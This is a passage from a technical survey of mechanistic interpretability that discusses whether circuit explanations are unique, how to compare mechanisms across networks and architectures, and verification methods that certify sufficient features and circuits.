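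This reply works only if the competing explanations lead to the same conclusions about the intended use. In Yavuz's experiment, someone who wants to change the answer to "Simba" can patch either of two separate groups of neurons. But protecting only one group would not prevent that change, because patching the other is enough to cause it.

Some practical uses also require agreement between explanations. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale argues that two competent analysts with the same system and tool should produce compatible accounts. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to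 a small circuit mainly in late layers. Even among pairs of circuits of the same size, 27% differed in which layers mattered most.

Having several valid explanations is a bigger problem for people who believe that a network really implements one particular algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that they can't claim to have found that algorithm unless the evidence rules out the others.

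### Simplicity as a way to choose

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Sometimes we cannot use simplicity to choose between valid explanations, even in principle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a symmetry of the model turns one minimal explanation into another. Any measure of simplicity that respects the symmetry must give both explanations the same score.

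Proving that an explanation is the simplest can also take a lot of work. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one working example is enough to show that some circuit of a given size suffices. To show that no smaller circuit does, researchers have to rule out every one, and the total work is the sum of the work for each. GPT-2 Small has 156 main components, including its attention heads. If someone finds a working circuit with four of them, there are more than 630,000 smaller circuits to rule out.

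### Measuring simplicity in bits

Counting units is a crude measure of simplicity, because a circuit with three complicated parts may be harder to describe than one with ten simple parts. In their compositional interpretability framework, Gauderis and colleagues instead count the bits needed to describe the circuit. They state the framework in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, but readers can follow the main ideas with only a wiring diagram.

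The boxes in the diagram represent the network's parts, and the wires show which part passes information to which. The diagram does not specify what each box computes, so the framework adds a function for each one. A reader can describe a box from its place in the diagram or from what it computes, and the two descriptions must agree. For example, it is wrong to label a box an animal detector because of its position if it actually detects colour.

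Their two measures, the length of an explanation and the length of the corrections it needs, come from the minimum description length principle in statistics. Statisticians have to trade the two off because real-world data are noisy. But the network is completely known, so the researchers can treat faithfulness as a constraint. They set a maximum error for each part, then look for the shortest explanation that stays within those limits.

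The limit can instead apply only to the network as a whole. This allows shorter explanations, including ones whose parts span several layers. But a part of the explanation may then no longer correspond to any particular component of the original network.

Gauderis and colleagues divide an explanation's length into two parts. The representation cost is the objective part, which covers the boxes and wiring, and the interpretation cost is the part that depends on the reader. They prove that their sum is at least the length of the shortest possible description of the explanation, so reducing the sum lowers an upper bound on how long the explanation has to be.

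A refinement redraws the diagram without changing what the network does. The parsimony criterion says that a refinement which lowers the representation cost gives a better explanation exactly when

representation cost saved ≥ interpretation cost added.

Suppose a network takes 200 bits to represent and 60 to interpret, for a total of 260. A refinement that saves 40 bits of representation but adds 25 bits of interpretation lowers the total to 245, so it is worth making. For a reader less familiar with the new parts, the same refinement might add 55 bits of interpretation. The total would then rise to 275, and that reader would be better off with the original.

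The paper's example is a small classifier that takes 64 input numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. In the original diagram, some information flows from the animal pathway to the colour output, which does not use it. The refined diagram removes that link. The researchers count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire. The last column shows the results if each parameter takes only 1 bit.

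| Description of the classifier | Parameters | Boxes and wires | Total bits | Total with 1-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 256 | 3 | 2,096 | 304 |
| Original diagram with the unused link | 208 | 10 | 1,824 | 368 |
| Refined diagram | 200 | 9 | 1,744 | 344 |

Removing the unused link saves bits under both encodings, because it eliminates parameters as well as wiring. But splitting the single box into separate pathways saves 352 bits under the original encoding and adds 40 under the other. So the choice between the single box and the refined diagram depends on which encoding someone uses.

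Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing an encoding that gives shorter descriptions to structures people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones. If the encoding ranks models by how hard they are to interpret, every refinement that shortens the representation meets the parsimony criterion. To use this guarantee, however, researchers would first need to know which models people find easier to interpret.

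The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. In the classifier example, the researchers argue that separating the two pathways does not make them harder to interpret, but they do not measure this. Description length also cannot be used to choose between mirror-image explanations, because both take the same number of bits.

### Choosing an abstraction for a purpose

In Jenner's research agenda, which introduced the local consistency test, the best abstraction depends on what someone wants to predict. Human understanding is only one possible aim. An abstraction could also help detect anomalies or simplify proofs about programs, and neither use requires a person to read it.

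An abstraction in this agenda discards some of the information in each state of a computation. Jenner initially left open whether there is always a single smallest abstraction that passes the test and still predicts what its user cares about, but later proved that there is, provided that consistency is exact. Jenner constructs it by starting with the information the user wants, adding whatever is needed to work out the next abstract state, and repeating until nothing more is needed.

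This seems to solve the problem of identifiability, because each purpose has exactly one smallest abstraction, but that abstraction may reveal nothing about the mechanism. If we want to predict the output of network A, the smallest abstraction of its hidden layer is the single number S + z, which is already the output. The map from the hidden layer to the abstract state computes this number, so the abstraction only has to copy it. If we only want to know whether the output is even, the abstract state is "even" or "odd". Networks B and C have the same smallest abstractions, although they add the digits differently.

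Jenner concluded that the map from the network to the abstraction must also be simple. Otherwise the map itself can perform the network's computation, which can also happen when learned alignment maps are too flexible. In practice, consistency will usually be only approximate, so the uniqueness result no longer applies and researchers have to weigh an abstraction's accuracy against its size. Jenner later became unsure whether smallest abstractions in this sense are useful at all.

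The agenda also gives a pragmatic reason to study mechanisms. A simple program guaranteed to behave like the network would be very useful even if it worked completely differently. But Jenner suspects, without proof, that for complicated networks the most practical way to get a reliable approximation across many inputs is to follow the network's internal structure. If so, even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to prefer explanations that match the mechanism.

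### When no single algorithm fits

A network may also process different inputs in different ways, so no single algorithm explains all of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They used DAS to test several high-level models at every layer. They could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only their total at layer 11. Between those layers, every model that described an intermediate step was only partly accurate. Of the partial sums, X + Y fit best, probably because the network works from left to right and has no information about Z when it processes Y.

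An explanation with an IIA of 70% may be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore divide the inputs among several high-level models. In their illustration, a network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if X is larger. The last model is trivial because its only intermediate value is the final answer.

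Assigning every input to the trivial model would give perfect faithfulness but explain nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure an explanation's strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. This is one way to take account of how much an explanation claims. For each required level of IIA, they look for the strongest combination:

1. For each model, record which pairs of inputs pass the interchange test.
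2. Start with the inputs that pass most often, and add more for as long as the average stays at or above the required level.
3. Give these inputs to the model that can cover the most, then repeat with the remaining inputs.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate 64 logical expressions. When they required an IIA of 100%, individual models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80%, individual models covered every input, so combining them didn't help. Combinations also did better than individual models on the addition task at strict levels of faithfulness.

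These gains may partly reflect how the procedure selects inputs. It assigns an input to a model because the input did well in that model's tests, and it scores only pairs of inputs assigned to the same model. If three models each cover a third of the inputs, two thirds of all pairs go untested. The groups also may not follow any rule that a person could state. A list that assigns each of 64 inputs to one of three models takes about 101 bits. A rule such as "X is at most 3" would be much shorter, and researchers could test it on inputs not used in the assignment.

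## Whether two networks or two tasks share an explanation

Researchers also want to know when an explanation of one network holds for another. If a small language model and a large one solve a task the same way, studying the small one is enough. But a single network can have several valid explanations, so two networks may seem to differ only because researchers chose different explanations for them.

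### Why networks cannot be matched part by part

Comparing two networks unit by unit fails even if they have the same layout. Swapping the two units of network A, along with their weights, leaves every output unchanged but puts z where x + y used to be. If two networks have different numbers of layers, their layers can't be matched one to one. Architectures also differ in how they use earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer uses attention to access all of them, while a recurrent network or a state-space model processes tokens in order and carries a fixed-size summary from one step to the next.

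Even within one network, the parts that do a job can change during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied how Pythia models perform the name-completion task IOI at different points in training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one attention head began copying the right name after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the overall algorithm stayed the same.

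Activation size is also a poor guide to whether two networks share an explanation. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares a transformer with Mamba, a state-space language model. The causally important activations are much smaller on average in Mamba, but their cumulative effect on the output is similar.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point out that comparing weights fails when someone reorders or rescales the units. The result of comparing outputs depends on the chosen inputs, so this method can miss a backdoor, a hidden rule that acts only on inputs with a particular trigger. They trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9, but comparing outputs on clean pictures missed the change.

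The paper's own measure, tensor similarity, uses only the weights and did detect the backdoor. It equals 1 exactly when one network's outputs are always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. It works only for networks built entirely from additions and multiplications, which excludes ordinary transformers. It also compares the functions that networks compute, not the algorithms they use to compute them, so it could not distinguish networks A, B and C.

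### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is a well-known case in which networks produce the same outputs with apparently different algorithms. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks place the numbers on a circle, with each number t at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that emerges in training. A network usually has several circles with different values of k.

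Earlier work had found that such networks add the angles of the two inputs, a and b, as if turning the hand of a clock. Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock algorithm and described an alternative, the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice of the disc contains it. This works because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Both algorithms give every candidate answer c a score and choose the highest:

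Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza score depend on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, the correct answer to 10 + 3 scores 1 in the Clock algorithm and 0.26 in the Pizza algorithm. For 1 + 7, the inputs lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer has a Pizza score of 0. Networks compensate for this by combining circles. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

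The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores from each isolated circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale where 0 means that distance determines the score completely. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

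Two papers from 2025, with several researchers in common, dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, see both as versions of one algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The modulus here, 59, is prime and can't be split up like this, so each unit responds to a group of answers that are close together on one circle. The network outputs the answer that the groups have in common. The number of circles the network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

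In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They took two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza, and examined the values that enter the first layer of units after attention. In both networks, these values formed the same disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance.

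The shared disc is strong evidence against the original labels, since the Clock algorithm predicts points on the rim. But the disc describes only one stage of the computation, so it does not by itself explain why the two networks' final scores depend so differently on distance. The algorithm McCracken and colleagues propose is also a template that allows different low-level implementations, so two networks may both fit it even if a more detailed explanation fits only one of them.

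### Explanations with the same implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define when two explanations are the same without comparing their variables. They call a network an implementation of an explanation if the explanation is a faithful abstraction of the network. They call two explanations interpretively equivalent if the two have exactly the same implementations.

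The definition needs a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that without one, equivalence would mean only that two networks have equal outputs, since any two such networks share the chain from input to output as an explanation. They also show that a larger network could run both networks side by side and average their outputs, so that both original circuits would be valid abstractions of it.

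When two explanations are only roughly equivalent, d_interp measures the distance between their sets of implementations. It is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other set. Suppose we could place implementations on a line, with those of one explanation at 0, 1 and 2 and those of another at 1, 2 and 5. The implementation at 5 is 3 away from its nearest neighbour in the other set, and no other implementation is farther from its own, so d_interp = 3.

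Interpretive compression, κ, is the largest distance between any two implementations of the same explanation. It reflects how much the explanation leaves unspecified. In the example, κ is 2 for one explanation and 4 for the other. An explanation that specifies every weight has only one implementation, so κ = 0. The input–output chain has the greatest compression because every network with the right outputs implements it.

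### The congruity algorithm

Nobody can list all the implementations of an explanation, particularly one that nobody has written down. Sun and Toneva therefore create some by changing the network. If a component plays no part in a task, overwriting it should produce a new network with the same explanation. Their algorithm compares two networks as follows:

1. Make two variants of each network by overwriting components that do not matter for the task.
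2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by finding the best linear map from each one's activations to the other's, and taking the larger of the two errors.
4. Score 1 if the two variants of network 1 are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of network 2, and 0 otherwise. Then repeat the comparison with the networks' roles reversed.
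5. After n rounds, add up all the scores to get s. The congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss and the scores add up to about 1 per round, so the congruity is close to 1. If variants are always closer to others in their own set, the scores add up to 2 per round and the congruity is 0. A total of 13 after ten rounds gives a congruity of 0.7.

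The formula can give misleading results in unusual cases. Network A has no spare components, so its only variant is itself. If we compare it with an exact copy, every distance is zero, every comparison scores 1, and the congruity is 0. The opposite error can occur when the variants of one network are nearly identical and those of the other are scattered around them in many directions, farther from each other than from the centre. One comparison then always scores 1 and the other always scores 0, so the congruity is 1 even though the sets don't overlap. Reporting the two comparisons separately would reveal the second error.

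### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva present three theorems that relate explanations to activations. The theorem that gives an upper bound says that, for explanations E₁ and E₂ of two networks,

d_interp(E₁, E₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

d_repr is the distance between the networks' activations, as in step 3, except that the linear maps are not allowed to stretch the activations. ω is the error from using activations in place of the circuit. Each δ measures how far a network's layers are from being linear transformations of its output, and Δ is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs.

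Compression can account for most of this bound. Suppose κ₁ = 0.3, κ₂ = 0.4, ω = 0.05, d_repr = 0.1, each δ is 0.05 and Δ = 0.02. The bound is then 1.02, and perfectly matching activations would lower it only to 0.92. Similar activations can therefore establish that two explanations are close, but only if neither explanation leaves much undetermined.

The lower bound should show that different activations imply different explanations:

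d_interp(E₁, E₂) ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1),

where L limits how much a change in the circuit can change the activations. But a lemma in the paper's appendix proves that d_repr is never greater than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, and the theorem says only that a distance can't be negative. The problem comes from the paper's definition of a representation, which requires every layer to be nearly a linear transformation of the output. Two networks with similar outputs must then have similar layers, whatever algorithms they use.

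The remaining theorem concerns p, the probability that a comparison scores 1:

p ≥ 1 − P(two variants of E₁ are more than κ₁ + ε apart) − P(a variant of E₁ and one of E₂ are less than d_interp − ε apart).

The theorem allows any positive ε. If ε is very large, both probabilities are zero, so the theorem would imply that p is 1 for every pair of networks, but p is about one half for indistinguishable networks. The proof works if κ₁ + 2ε is at most d_interp, so the guarantee applies only to explanations that are farther apart than the compression of E₁. The support for congruity as a practical test therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

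### Permutations, names and parts of speech

In the first experiment, a network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task. Four first sort the list and then, for example, check whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for instance by replacing each number with a count of how many others are smaller.

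Each algorithm was compiled into a transformer, and InterpBench's training method was used to produce 100 variants of it. The variants had between two and six layers and between two and eight attention heads per layer, and all were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how much the algorithms had in common.

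This is good evidence that congruity does not simply detect similar architectures. It is less clear how the method would handle networks that learn the same algorithm independently, because all 100 variants of an algorithm learned to match the same compiled network.

In their second experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification (IOI). They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known IOI circuit, and recorded activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They conclude that Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M are interpretively equivalent on this task, so interpreting the smaller model is enough.

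The grouping agrees with earlier circuit studies. In GPT-2, some heads that suppress repeated words lower the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia, heads of this kind help by suppressing the wrong name. The match is not exact, because Pythia-160M also lacks the heads that larger Pythia models use to detect duplicate words. At a coarser level, both families use heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, so whether their algorithms differ also depends on the level of detail.

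Another possible explanation for the result is that all Pythia models share an architecture and training setup, which may make their activations similar whether or not they use the same algorithm. A stronger test would include models from different families that use the same algorithm, or models from one family that use different algorithms.

Two pairs of models do not fit the grouping. Pythia-160M had unusually high congruity with GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva suggest, but did not test, that their name-copying heads may have similar representations. Patching those heads with the same inputs in both models could test this. With only ten variants per model, it would also help to check whether both comparisons in the algorithm came out near one half or whether two unequal results cancelled out.

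The third experiment compared how GPT-2 names a word's part of speech after seeing a few examples, such as "tree: noun", with how it predicts the next word in 100 sentences from the web. Average congruity between the two tasks was 0.48 for all predicted tokens. It was about the same for articles and prepositions, but higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and the punctuation that ends a sentence. Sun and Toneva had expected the higher congruity because predicting such tokens depends mostly on grammar.

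This is the weakest of the three results. The overall score of 0.48 is higher than the average between different sorting algorithms, although next-word prediction involves far more than grammar. Using the same network on both sides may raise the score. The theorems also assume that both networks perform the same task with similar outputs, which is not true here. The differences between kinds of token are more informative than the scores, but they don't show that GPT-2 uses its part-of-speech circuit to close a bracket. Showing that would require intervening on the circuit during next-word prediction.

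### How much interpretation the method needs

In the slides for their talk, Sun and Toneva ask whether we can tell that two networks use the same algorithm "without having to fully interpret either one". Their method still requires some interpretation, because someone has to know which components are irrelevant, even if nobody writes down an algorithm. For IOI, that knowledge came from years of circuit research. For parts of speech, they first had to find the important heads by patching.

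They reply that the method avoids the hard part of circuit discovery, which is finding a minimal circuit. It needs only a set of components that can be removed without affecting behaviour, and quick scoring methods can find candidates. But components that are unimportant individually may matter together, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. Overwriting several of them could change the algorithm the variants are supposed to preserve.

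The level of explanation also depends entirely on how researchers produce the variants, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge. If researchers may replace anything that leaves the outputs intact, the method comes closer to comparing only outputs. If they may replace only a few heads, the variants keep many details unrelated to the algorithm, which may make networks look different. Choosing between these options requires some idea of what the explanation should contain.

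Sun and Toneva warn that the linear measure of distance may not suit activations that lie on complicated curved surfaces. Modular addition shows why they require a good fit in both directions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network which keeps its two inputs separate arranges their values on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, in four dimensions. A linear map can flatten the torus into the disc of the Pizza network by adding pairs of coordinates, but no linear map can recover the torus from the disc. A one-way comparison could therefore treat the two as the same. A non-linear measure might detect more similarities, but it would carry the same risk as a flexible alignment map.

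### One test across architectures

Researchers can instead use interventions to test the same hypothesis in each architecture. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) did this with a recall task in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. A network reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by a key such as C, and must give its value, 3. The usual explanation of how a transformer does this is induction, in which one layer stores each key at the position of its value, and a later layer finds the stored key and copies the value.

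The researchers replaced the relevant key in the list with a different one, which made the network fail. They then restored the original activations at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring them at the value's position brings back the right answer, the network has stored the key there, as induction predicts. If the right answer returns only when they restore the activations at the final key's position, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest networks.

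| Architecture | Normal input | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The induction explanation holds for the transformer and for Based, which combines simplified attention with short convolutions (operations that mix each token with the few before it). Mamba and DeltaNet are nearly as accurate but fail the test for induction. Architecture did not completely determine the result, since one smaller Mamba network retrieved the value in its second layer instead of its first.

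The researchers then patched activations inside Mamba's layers and found instead that both steps of induction take place within one layer. Mamba's short convolution links keys with values, and its state-space component retrieves them. When the convolution no longer had access to the previous token, Mamba failed to learn the task. Mamba therefore fits the hypothesis that a network links first and retrieves afterwards, but not the hypothesis about where the link is stored.

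The result at this finer level agrees with an earlier comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), *Towards Universality*. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from transformers and Mamba models, and found that most features were similar. The induction circuits were also structured similarly, except that Mamba writes information about a token into its state one position later.

Arora and colleagues also tested whether the explanations carry over to another task. They generated texts from an artificial grammar in which a key and its value need not be next to each other. Each architecture used the same mechanism as it had on the simpler task. But when the researchers removed Mamba's short convolutions, it instead learned the new task by two-layer induction, as a transformer does.

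Grant and colleagues found a larger difference in a task where the network must give as many responses as it has seen symbols. They tested the same candidate programs on recurrent networks and two-layer transformers, nearly all of which were more than 99% accurate. The recurrent networks kept a running count, which went up with each symbol and down with each response. The transformers without position information recomputed the count at every step, adding 1 for each symbol and subtracting 1 for each response. Both methods give 2 after three symbols and one response. But changing the stored count in a recurrent network changes how many responses follow, while a transformer of this kind loses the change at the next step because it recomputes the count from the original tokens. Grant and colleagues prove that transformers without enough attention layers cannot carry a running total from step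 to step, so more training would not make the recurrent networks' explanation true of these transformers.

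## Comparing explanations by what they prove

Most of the evidence so far comes from running networks on samples of inputs, so a failure on an untested input can go unnoticed. Engineers who verify software handle the same problem with a different kind of abstraction. Causal abstraction requires the simple model to match the network under interventions, whereas an abstraction in program verification is a simplified program that returns a range of outputs guaranteed to contain the true one. Researchers have applied the verification approach to neural networks, which lets them judge an explanation by what it helps them prove.

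### Sufficient features

Abstract interpretation computes such ranges by running a network on whole sets of inputs at once. If a unit computes 2a − b, and a and b each lie between 0.9 and 1, its value must lie between 0.8 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that contains every possible output for those inputs, so a property that holds for the whole range also holds for the network on those inputs. But the range may be too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for how a and b are related. If they are always equal, the unit's value stays between 0.9 and 1. A property can therefore fail somewhere in the range and still be true of the network.

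These ranges can be used to check explanations that consist of input features. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing their values keeps the predicted class the same, however the other features vary within a stated region. Such a set is also called an abductive explanation. It is minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient.

Suppose a network computes the score 3u + v − 1 and predicts the positive class when the score is above 0. The input is (1, 1), and each feature can range from 0 to 1. The table shows the true range of the score and the ranges from two abstractions. One abstraction widens the true range by 2.5 in each direction, and the other widens it by 1.

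| Features fixed at 1 | True range | Widened by 2.5 | Widened by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 3 | −3.5 to 5.5 | −2 to 4 |
| v | 0 to 3 | −2.5 to 5.5 | −1 to 4 |
| u | 2 to 3 | −0.5 to 5.5 | 1 to 4 |
| u and v | 3 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 2 to 4 |

Fixing u alone is sufficient, but fixing v alone is not, because the score can still fall to 0. The coarser abstraction can certify only that fixing both u and v is sufficient, and that pair is not minimal. The finer abstraction can certify that u alone is sufficient.

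This test works for any method that selects or ranks features. The gradient ranks u first, so its top feature passes, while a method that chose v would fail. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) tested Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for sufficient features by sampling. For a classifier of handwritten digits, only 25% of Anchors explanations and 22% of SIS explanations were sufficient. The shares were 17% and 6% on traffic signs, and 3% and 0% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

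The result also depends on the region. If u and v could vary only between 0.9 and 1, the score would never fall below 2.6, so the empty set would be sufficient even though the network uses both features. In the experiments on digits, raising the largest permitted change per pixel from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation size from 59 pixels to 219. The sizes of two explanations are therefore comparable only if both cover the same region.

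### Merging neurons

The standard way to find a minimal set starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each attempt requires a proof about the network, which can take very long if the network is large. Bassan and colleagues therefore carry out many of these proofs on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly on the permitted inputs, such as units whose values all stay close to 1, and replace them with the range of values they can contribute to the next layer. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is then provably sufficient for the original. This guarantee does not hold for a surrogate like LIME's, because its output may differ from the network's in either direction.

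For each feature, the procedure works as follows:

1. Build a small network, at first with 10% of the original neurons, and try to free the feature.
2. If the output ranges rule out a change of class, free it.
3. Otherwise, find an input for which the small network allows another class, and run the original network on it. If the class really changes, the feature must stay fixed.
4. If the class does not change, the merging may be to blame. Split some of the merged neurons and try again, if necessary until the original network is restored.

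| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 0.4 million | 4.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Largest change per pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average time without merging | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Average time with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit for the sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Average size without merging | 409 of 784 pixels | 449 of 1,024 | 502 of 1,024 |
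| Average size with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Given enough time, both procedures reach the same explanation, so the differences in size come from the time limit. Even with merging, explaining one traffic sign took almost three hours on average.

### Freeing many features at once

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees features in batches. This is difficult because two features may be irrelevant individually but matter together. For example, if the score is u + v − 0.5 and the input is (1, 1), freeing either feature leaves a score of at least 0.5, but freeing both allows a score of −0.5.

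FAME uses linear bounds on how close each rival class can come to overtaking the predicted one. These bounds give every feature a worst-case contribution toward each rival, and a batch of features is safe to free if its total contribution stays within the margin for every rival. Suppose the margins against two rivals are 10 and 20, and three features have contributions of (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). FAME finds the largest share of any margin that each feature would use, and first picks the feature for which this share is smallest. This is the third feature, at 30%, followed by the first, at 40%. Adding the second would raise the total for the first rival to 12, which exceeds the margin of 10, so the second feature stays fixed.

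FAME then recomputes the bounds for a smaller region, in which only a limited number of additional features may change at once. The tighter bounds often let it free more features. It repeats this until it frees no more features, then tests the remaining ones individually.

The main comparison is with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, which relies on an exact verifier. The networks were tiny. The fully connected ones had two hidden layers of 10 units, and the convolutional ones had two layers of four filters followed by a layer of 20 units. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time.

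| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and its explanations were smaller on three and larger on one. Running VERIX+ afterwards guarantees a minimal set, but this extra step removed only about nine features on average on one network and fewer than one on the others. On the last network, FAME's explanations were smaller on average than the minimal ones from VERIX+ alone. This is possible because no feature can be removed from a minimal set, but a different set may still be smaller.

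The researchers also tested FAME on ResNet-2B, a deeper CIFAR-10 classifier with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, compared with 5.5 in a single round. The paper reports an average of only 241 for the complete procedure. These averages are hard to interpret because the final step should never reduce the number of freed pixels.

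### Certified circuits

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) extends these guarantees to circuits. It combines a network and its circuit into one larger network, then uses a verifier to bound how much their outputs differ. One guarantee covers every input in a region while the components outside the circuit keep fixed values. The other keeps the input fixed and lets those components take any values that inputs in a region could give them.

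In image classifiers, circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs met the first guarantee in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Certified circuits met it every time and had at most about three more components on average. Finding a certified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes, while finding a sampled one took less than a second. Circuits found by replacing outside activations with zeros or averages met the second guarantee in 33% to 63% of cases, and certification took up to 90 minutes.

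### Compact proofs

The guarantees so far cover small regions around particular inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead proved lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs, and used the proofs to assess explanations of how the models work. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, a network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to.

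Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy without any explanation. But a good explanation should make the proof shorter by showing which cases don't need separate checks. The researchers therefore wrote programs that compute a lower bound on accuracy, and proved that each program's bound is valid for any network of this type. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations its program performs. The program uses the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out, whereas an ordinary ablation would use an average or a sample.

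One proof splits the network into its attention and copying parts and shows that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
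| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

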